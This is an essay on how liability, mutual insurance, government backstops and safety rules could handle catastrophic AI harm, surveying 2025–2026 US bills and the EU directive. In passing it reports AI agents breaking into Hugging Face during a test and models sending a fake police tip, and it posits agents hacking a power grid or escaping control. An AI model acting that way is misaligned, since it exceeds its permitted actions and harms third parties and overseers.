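*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes that the leading AI developers set up a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents and pay for shared safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits won't do these things, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement instead of an expert investigation. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they stand to gain if AI insurance grows.

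The members would pay for a disaster up to an agreed total. The developer responsible would owe the rest, and its victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay. Suppose five developers agreed to cover losses of up to $100 billion, at $20 billion each. If a member with only $20 billion caused a $100 billion loss, its victims would receive the full amount instead of a fifth of it.

Equal sharing would weaken a rich developer's incentive to take the precaution, though. A developer with $237 billion saves $500 million a year by taking it outside the mutual, but $100 million inside, because the other four members would pay most of the bill for an accident. To restore the incentive, the mutual would have to charge careless members more or require all members to take the precaution.

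The members would have good reason to enforce such a rule, because if one of them took the precaution, the other four would save a combined $400 million a year. Like reactor owners, they also share a reputation. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and strict new rules that would hurt Anthropic too.

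They are also fierce competitors. A developer might hesitate to show its rivals how its models failed, and a member that was behind might support strict standards mainly to slow the leader. If all five thought a precaution would lose them too much business, they could leave it out of the standards.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite two precedents for insurers reducing risk. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual promoted brick houses in Philadelphia from 1752, and American insurers founded a research institute in 1959 that developed crash ratings for cars. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but more than half the century had passed before it was founded. Fires and car crashes also happen often enough for insurers to learn what prevents them, whereas a mutual for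 AI disasters would have few accidents to learn from and would have to rely on tests and near misses.

### Building a larger insurance market

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes four government interventions to help build a strong American market for AI insurance. Allen mainly wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, and he worries that insurers' retreat will slow it down.

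A larger insurance market would help businesses and victims with ordinary losses, but it would have to grow enormously to pay for a catastrophe. If the cover available to one developer rose tenfold, from $500 million to $5 billion, insurers would pay a twentieth of a $100 billion loss. The developer would still be responsible for the rest, and victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay. A developer with $20 billion and a premium that reflected its precautions would still refuse to take the $400 million precaution, because it would save only $125 million a year by doing so. Faster adoption of AI could also make the worst case larger, because more businesses would depend on the same few models.

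The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could put pressure on the directors of AI companies. Six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls in September 2026. Sacks wrote that if staff reported a safety problem under that agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny cover to the company's directors, who might then have to pay damages themselves. This would give directors a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

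### A federal backstop

Some people in the industry want the government to promise a backstop that would cover losses above what private parties can pay. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* also calls for financial backstops, but alongside licensing, independent safety tests and liability. It argues that the law shields shareholders from a company's debts on the understanding that someone can compensate the people the company harms.

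With a government backstop, taxpayers would bear the top layer of losses. Developers' level of care would depend on where the backstop started and what they paid for it. For the activity in the running example, the table shows how much the $400 million precaution would save two strictly liable developers each year, assuming customers would stay with them after an accident.

| Arrangement | Developer with $237 billion | Developer with $20 billion |
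|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $500 million | $100 million |
| Five-member mutual with equal shares | $100 million | $100 million |
| Free backstop for losses above $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| The same backstop, with a fee that reflects the precaution | $500 million | $500 million |

A free backstop compensates the poorer developer's victims without changing that developer's decision. But it removes most of the richer developer's reason to take the precaution, and it leaves taxpayers covering $80 billion that the company could have paid. The terrorism backstop also charges nothing in advance, but AI developers can do far more to prevent a disaster than building owners can.

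A fee that fell when a developer took more care would solve this problem. To set the fee, the government would have to estimate the risk from each developer, as in Trout's plan to make the government the insurer of last resort. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that insurers struggle to cover AI because the dangers are too new and poorly understood for anyone to know their probability. A government agency would have the same difficulty estimating the risk.

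Congress could instead start each developer's backstop at the most that developer could pay. Anthropic would then be responsible for the full cost of a $100 billion accident, and even a free backstop wouldn't weaken its incentive to prevent one. But a developer could lower its threshold by paying its cash out to shareholders or promising more of it to suppliers, so Congress would also have to require it to keep a minimum amount of cash.

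Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the competing AI proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon. For now, victims would bear any losses that the developer and its insurers couldn't pay for, unless Congress voted to help them after the disaster.

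## Should liability replace safety rules or support them?

A government might prefer to make AI developers take precautions beforehand, because so little money would be available after a disaster. It could do this through regulation, meaning rules that a company has to follow whether or not it has harmed anyone. A regulator could order the company in the running example to buy the $400 million precaution, and shut the company down if it refused. It would matter much less that the company has only $20 billion, because it could easily afford the precaution, though not the accident.

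Regulators make mistakes too. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

### Shavell's four considerations

One argument for liability is that a company usually knows its own plant better than any official does. If the company is strictly liable and can pay for the harm it causes, it will compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, so no agency has to. A regulator without that knowledge has to give every company the same rule. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the best uniform rule makes low-risk companies take too much care and lets high-risk companies take too little.

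Companies have less of an advantage over regulators in judging catastrophic risks. A company that has never had a meltdown has learned little about how likely one is, while a regulator can collect near misses and test results from the whole industry. In Shavell's model, a rule can compensate when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

A company's inability to pay for the harm it might cause is a reason to use regulation rather than rely on liability alone. The company in the running example would buy the precaution only if a rule required it. Even then, it would carry on an activity that isn't worth its risk, so the regulator would also have to be willing to refuse it a licence.

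Inspectors can enforce a safety rule without waiting for anyone to sue. This favours regulation for disasters that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, such as a pandemic of unknown origin or human extinction, but it hardly matters for a reactor meltdown, where a lawsuit is likely.

The cost of running each system matters more for everyday risks than for catastrophic ones. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in a garden, where the threat of a lawsuit is a cheaper way to make him careful than a system of permits. For air pollution, rules are cheaper than lawsuits from everyone who breathes it. Catastrophic risks often come from a few large companies, which inspectors can visit. Suppose an accident that does $100 billion of harm has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and the lawsuits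 afterward would cost $5 billion. The lawsuits would then cost an average of $50 million a year, and inspecting the company might cost about the same. Both sums are small compared with the $500 million of expected harm that the precaution prevents each year.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that governments should regulate activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. His argument for regulation is even stronger for catastrophes, mainly because companies could pay for only a small part of the harm.

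### The dispute over AI

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps in the governance of advanced AI until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

Weil's best argument is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't write down the precautions that would achieve it. Rules, like negligence, also give a developer that follows established practice no further reason to look for something better, whereas strict liability does. He also thinks rules would slow innovation more than liability would for the same reduction in risk, because regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax.

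This is a good argument against rules that prescribe particular precautions. But a regulator could set a test that a model has to pass and let the developer work out how. Liability also gives a developer little reason to search for better methods if most of the harm would exceed what it can pay.

Weil says that van der Merwe and his co-authors object that tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms, that courts develop it too slowly, and that some developers will go ahead despite the threat of liability because they misjudge the risk. Weil would deal with very large harms through near-miss damages. He wants legislatures to settle the rules in advance, so that developers can respond to what they expect to pay before any court makes an award. For developers that misjudge the risk, he would make insurance compulsory and require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities.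 Before deploying a model, a developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer that the model was safe, or persuade investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk.

Weil admits that the insurance requirement is partly regulation. An agency would have to decide which abilities were dangerous and how much insurance each one required, so it would need some of the knowledge that Weil thinks regulators lack. And because so little insurance is available, a $100 billion requirement would effectively ban any developer that didn't have nearly that much money of its own.

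The two sides also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest as a possible model for AI. Weil replies that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but not how to make AI safe, so he wants AI developers, or their private insurers, to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

### What liability handles badly

Weil accepts that liability does little about racing between developers. In his example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that injures people. Victims might sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta liable for starting this chain of events.

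Racing can lead even a fully liable developer to take too little care. Suppose two developers have an even chance of being first to release a product, and the winner will earn $10 billion in profits. If one delays for six months to do safety work, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm that it would have had to pay for, but its chance of winning falls to 20%. That costs it $3 billion in expected profits, so it doesn't wait. Most of that $3 billion would go to its rival, so society wouldn't lose it. If a rule made both developers wait, each would still have an even chance of winning.

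A developer might respond to strict liability or strict rules by moving abroad. In *The limits of liability*, Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, so that victims could still collect. He also thinks liability has little influence on governments, because the law often protects them from lawsuits and officials care more about political consequences than damages. Regulation would have some of the same difficulty influencing a government that took over the leading AI companies.

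Weil would fill these gaps with other policies, including subsidies for safety research, exemptions from competition law so that developers could agree to slow down, and perhaps direct rules on publishing models. His case for relying mainly on liability is strong for harm that a developer could pay for, but for larger harm his plan depends on punitive damages that American courts don't award and insurance that nobody sells. Until that changes, safety rules would have to provide most of the protection.

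### Using rules and liability together

Many laws already combine liability with regulation. An American drug company has to test a medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue if the medicine injures them.

One reason to combine them is that companies often can't tell how much care a court will demand. Kolstad and colleagues studied this problem under negligence. A company that can pay any damages chooses its level of precaution *x* to minimise

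*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) × *A*(*x*).

*C* is the cost of the precaution, *A* is the expected harm, and *R* is the chance that a court will decide *x* was too little. More precaution reduces the company's expected damages by making both accidents and findings of negligence less likely. If the legal standard is very uncertain, as it may be for a new technology, a little more care hardly changes the company's chance of being found negligent, so it takes too little. If the company knows the standard fairly well but not exactly, a little more care may greatly reduce that chance, so it may take too much.

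Suppose the company in the running example could pay damages in full, but no court has ever judged its technology. It thinks a court would find it negligent 55% of the time without the $400 million precaution and 45% of the time with it. The precaution would reduce its expected damages from $550 million to $225 million a year. That saving of $325 million is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't buy it. A rule requiring the precaution would solve the problem.

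In the published version of *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) concluded that a safety rule can correct these errors, and that the rule should be less strict when companies also face liability. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a mild assumption that completed the argument.

Shavell also found that using both is often best, but his reason was that some injurers can't pay for the harm they cause and others are never sued. Suppose four companies each have a 1-in-100 chance a year of an accident. Two use a design whose accident would do $60 billion of harm, and two use a design whose accident would do $180 billion. In each pair, one company has $20 billion of assets and the other has $200 billion. Each company can spend $400 million a year to halve the chance, and another $400 million a year to halve it again.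 Ideally, the two companies with the more dangerous design would buy both precautions and the others would buy neither, but the regulator can't tell which design a company uses.

| Policy | Who takes precautions | Yearly gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | The rich company with the dangerous design buys both | $550 million |
| A rule requiring one precaution | All four buy one | $800 million |
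| A rule requiring both precautions | All four buy both | $400 million |
| Strict liability and a rule requiring one precaution | All four buy one, and the rich company with the dangerous design buys the other too | $850 million |

The combination works best here because the rule makes the poorer dangerous company buy one precaution, while liability gives the richer one a reason to buy both. But if all four companies had only $20 billion, adding liability to the rule would achieve nothing. Shavell likewise found in his model that when companies' assets are small enough compared with the harm, the rule should be as strict as it would be without liability. A government therefore shouldn't relax its rules on a catastrophic risk just because victims could sue.

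### Testing before release

A rule could require testing without telling a developer how to make its product safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make a product. The more novel the product, the more uncertain everyone is about the harm it could do. The developer can test it on a small group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Courts can make the developer pay for harm, but only up to the revenue it has earned.

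Suppose the developer could earn $10 billion from a product that is worth the same amount to its customers. The product has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm and is otherwise harmless. If the developer releases the product without testing, it expects to keep $9 billion, because it can pay no more in damages than the $10 billion it earned. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, because the product brings $10 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected harm.

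Now suppose the law requires a test that reveals whether the product is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it, because damages would take all of the developer's revenue and the developer would suffer from the harm like everyone else. Society gains $9 billion on average because the developer releases only a harmless product. In the model, combining liability with mandatory testing also leads the developer to choose the right degree of novelty whenever testing is worthwhile. Testing delays the release of products that turn out to be safe, but Guerreiro and colleagues expect the delay to be small because testing takes up little of a product's life.

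The result depends on victims being able to collect all of the revenue. If the developer could keep $1 billion, it would have a reason to release a product it knew to be harmful, unless its own share of the harm cost it more than that. The model also assumes that the test reveals all of the harm and that testing on a small group does little damage. AI tests can miss harm, and they can also cause serious damage themselves, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

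Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed their main conclusion in a later version of their preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Testing no longer removes all uncertainty in the model, so a developer with limited liability may still release a product that is too risky. In the example, if the test left a 10% chance of $200 billion of harm, the developer would be in the same position as before and would release the product.

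In the new model, developers can also be more optimistic than the regulator, which supports the concern van der Merwe and his co-authors raise about developers that misjudge the risk. Suppose the developer could pay any damages but thought the chance of harm was 1%. It would expect to pay $2 billion and would release the product, while a regulator that put the chance at 10% would expect $20 billion of harm. A tax set in advance wouldn't solve this, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it was.

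Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or only a limited test, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They compare the limited test to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. But they evaluate every policy using the regulator's estimate of the risk, and a regulator that was too pessimistic would block useful products.

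The new model doesn't show whether approval can replace liability, because it starts with a product the developer has already designed. In the earlier version, approval alone was not enough because developers still chose designs that were too risky. According to the 2026 paper, liability does work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

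### Protecting companies that follow the rules

Lawmakers who combine safety rules with liability have to decide what a company owes if it obeys the rules and still causes harm. Under a compliance defence, it would owe nothing. Companies favour this defence because they know in advance what they have to do. It also gives them a stronger reason to follow the rules.

The defence in effect turns strict liability into negligence, with the regulator deciding how much care is enough. So if a rule required the $400 million precaution but inspectors rarely checked, a company with $60 billion would obey the rule only if the defence were available.

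But the company then has no financial reason to do more than the rule requires. In the example of the four companies, the rich company with the dangerous design would stop at one precaution, and the yearly gain to society would fall from $850 million to $800 million. The loss grows when companies discover safer methods faster than regulators update the rules. Suppose a new measure costs $100 million a year and would prevent $300 million of the $500 million of expected harm that remains after the required precaution. A company that could pay for the whole accident would adopt the measure at once if it were still liable. With the defence, it would wait until the regulator required the measure, and society would lose $200 million for each year of delay.

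The defence also makes weak rules more valuable to companies. A company that persuades a regulator to drop a requirement saves the cost of the precaution and still owes nothing to the people it harms. It may hide a newly discovered danger because telling the regulator could lead to a stricter rule.

A legislature could limit these problems by denying the defence to companies that withheld information, or by treating compliance as evidence of care and letting courts decide whether a sensible company would have done more. It could also limit the protection to punitive damages. Compliant companies would then still have to compensate victims, so those able to pay would have a reason to do more than the rules require.

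The defence would do less damage to safety at a company with only $20 billion. Even without the defence, the new measure would save that company just $60 million a year, so it wouldn't spend the $100 million. But the defence would take away its victims' claim to the $20 billion. For a developer with Anthropic's $237 billion, the defence would remove a strong financial reason to go beyond the rules, and such a developer is likely to know much more than the regulator about how to do so.

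## What liability rules have lawmakers chosen for AI?

American lawmakers proposed many liability rules for AI in 2025 and 2026, including a compliance defence for the largest disasters, but Congress has enacted none of them. Its unfinished bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The European Union has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

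### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration has rejected new safety rules for AI and expects lawsuits under existing law to work better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends above all on making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, agrees. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

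Many lawyers doubt that existing law is strong enough. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue someone who intentionally broke into a computer. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI agent was doing. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that no one would be liable under current law. That warning is fair for the hacking laws and for developers that took reasonable care. A careless developer can still be sued for negligence, but few precedents show how much care the law requires.

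Existing law is clearer about the liability of the business that deploys the agent. An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its chatbot had given a customer. Victims may therefore find it easier to recover damages from the deployer, although Bessent wants the creators to pay. His argument also depends on the creators having enough money.

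On 9 October 2026, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force said it would not tolerate delays, but it specified no penalty, and its warning gives victims no new right to sue.

### Bills that would widen liability

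Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who disagrees with the White House about new legislation, argued at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that when a faulty product harms people, "the people who made it have to pay for it". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the safety agreement that AI companies had signed with the White House as unenforceable, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

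Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would treat AI systems as products. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, and the developer would then be strictly liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill had not moved beyond introduction by late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*.

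The strict liability claim matters most for dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove. To win a claim for careless design, a victim would usually have to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. The bill doesn't require this for strict liability, although a court might still ask about alternatives when deciding whether a system was defective. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer couldn't easily argue that a rogue agent's behaviour was separate from the product.

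Several other parts of the bill deal with problems that make ordinary liability weak:

- Victims could claim for financial injury, including purely economic loss.
- If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, victims could make the deployer pay in its place.
- Developers couldn't use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.
- Obeying safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but would not be a complete defence.

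The rule on insolvent developers would encourage businesses to buy AI from companies that can pay for accidents. But if a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, few of its customers could pay the remaining $80 billion. A customer that did pay could ask the developer to repay it, but the developer would have no money left.

A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's "substantial modification" of its system, but only if the developer had not authorised the change and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Developers that publish a model's weights would have difficulty using this exception, because they know that people will remove the model's safeguards.

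Under the bill, federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue, but companies could not. This list is narrower than the bill's other definitions suggest. A company such as Hugging Face might therefore have to rely on state law after an attack, even though the bill's stated purpose includes covering harm to businesses.

Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals specifically with hacking. He announced it in October 2026 with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

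The bill would largely solve the problem of proving intent, but developers would be liable only under a form of negligence. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agent broke into a hospital's computer systems. The criminal penalties could matter more than the damages, because an executive can go to prison even if the company is insolvent.

Two more drafts in Congress would extend liability. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone.

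Some states have considered going further than Congress. New Jersey's bill A5607 would make a chatbot's provider liable for any injury to a user, however careful the provider had been. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that the bill doesn't clearly require victims to prove that the chatbot was defective. One committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026, and in November it was awaiting action by another. The bill would do little about a catastrophe such as an attack on a power grid, because most victims would not be users of the chatbot involved.

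A Rhode Island bill, H 8052, would judge the AI system's conduct instead of the developer's. A developer would be liable if its system did something that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a person did it, provided neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system was at fault. BillTrack50 (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in April 2026.

Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons people nearby. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a careful human operator would not have made that mistake, even if the developer had tested the system thoroughly. An earlier version of the bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), gave developers a defence if the system had met the standard expected of a person doing the same job. It also stopped them from arguing that an AI system can't have a mental state,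 which would have made it easier to sue over a system's apparently deliberate actions.

Christopher Gilrein (2026), representing the technology industry group TechNet, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability would be inappropriate because courts usually reserve it for inherently dangerous activities. This objection is reasonable for an AI model that writes advertisements but weaker for one that can attack a power grid. The Future of Life Institute's model bill draws this distinction by applying strict liability only to developers of the most powerful systems, and only when those systems cause catastrophic harm.

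### Bills that would narrow liability

In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would have protected developers when the harm was catastrophic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also called SB 3444, defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. An AI model also had to cause the harm, or materially help to cause it, in one of two ways:

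- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would owe nothing for a critical harm it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model and, at release, had published a report summarising the results of its safety assessments.

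The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model, so a developer could comply by stating that no outsiders would. The bill set no maximum level of risk. A developer could also qualify by writing a similar protocol and agreeing to follow certain EU safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

The protection would have made some larger accidents cheaper for the developer. Suppose a careless developer's agent acts on its own and does $900 million of property damage without injuring anyone. The developer would owe the full $900 million, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion.

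OpenAI withdrew its support for this part of the bill in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said the company had supported the bill for its wider approach to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require outside audits of the largest developers. The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50, and the bill is effectively dead.

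US Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. She argues that current law exposes developers to unlimited risk even when a trained person uses the tool. According to NBC News, the protection wouldn't cover reckless or wilful misconduct, or self-driving vehicles. The bill has not become law. It would mainly affect individual mistakes, such as a doctor relying on a wrong diagnosis, and has little bearing on catastrophes.

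### Drafts about blocking models and state laws

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block the release or use of a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

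Published descriptions of Anthropic's draft cover testing, audits, incident reports and this power to block models, but don't include any new right to damages or protection from lawsuits. Like other safety rules, the blocking power would work even against a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

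Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A separate draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that this second override would last three years and leave general state laws in place. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore survive, but a state law that made only AI developers strictly liable might not, because a developer could argue that it regulated how companies build models.

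### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not for property or data used only for work, or for purely economic losses. The directive doesn't cap liability, whereas the 1985 version let countries cap a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products at €70 million or more.

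Victims still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

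Manufacturers also have a defence against liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries can restrict this defence, but where it applies, an AI developer has less reason to investigate dangers that science doesn't yet understand.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt. The German government approved its bill a year before the deadline. If a country is late, victims there generally can't sue a company under the directive and have to use the older national law. Models on the market before the deadline also stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

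A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI. It could have helped businesses and other victims who can't use the product directive. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those victims still depend on each country's own rules about fault.

### A $2 billion attack under three regimes

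Suppose a business gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent attacks a power company's computers to complete it. The attack does $2 billion of harm:

- Injuries and damage to private property cost $500 million.
- Individuals who were not injured lose $300 million in income.
- Companies suffer $1.2 billion of damage to their equipment.

The table shows what a developer would owe if it had taken reasonable care, and if it had been careless but not reckless. In both cases, the developer has enough money to pay and has met the conditions in SB 3444, and a court has found that the model was defective and caused all the harm.

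| Regime | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | $800 million | $2 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444 | nothing | nothing |
| EU product directive | $500 million | $1.7 billion or more, depending on national law |

Under the AI LEAD Act, individuals could recover compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost income. The figure for a careless developer includes $1.2 billion that companies could claim under state negligence law. Companies in Europe would likewise have to use national negligence law, and some countries would also make a careless developer pay for the lost income.

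SB 3444 would protect even the careless developer, because the agent acted on its own and did more than $1 billion of property damage. If a criminal had directed the attack, the bill would not protect the developer, since a person was involved and nobody used one of the listed weapons. Without the bill, the careless developer would owe $1.7 billion under ordinary American negligence law.

Suppose the attack has a 1-in-20 chance of happening each year, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $40 million a year on reasonable care. That spending would reduce the developer's expected damages by $80 million a year under the AI LEAD Act and by at least $72.5 million under the European rules. It would not reduce them at all under SB 3444, so the developer would have no reason to spend the money.

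Suppose the careful developer could halve the remaining risk with new safety research, which would prevent another $25 million of expected harm a year. The research would save the developer $10 million a year under the AI LEAD Act and $6.25 million under the European directive. Both regimes encourage some research beyond reasonable care, but neither makes the developer pay for all the harm to companies.

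None of these three regimes would require developers to insure against an accident or prove beforehand that they could pay for one. None sets payments according to the risk of a larger disaster that didn't happen. The AI LEAD Act would let the federal Attorney General seek civil penalties, but it has no formula linking them to risk. New Jersey's proposed penalty is a flat $5,000 for each violation.
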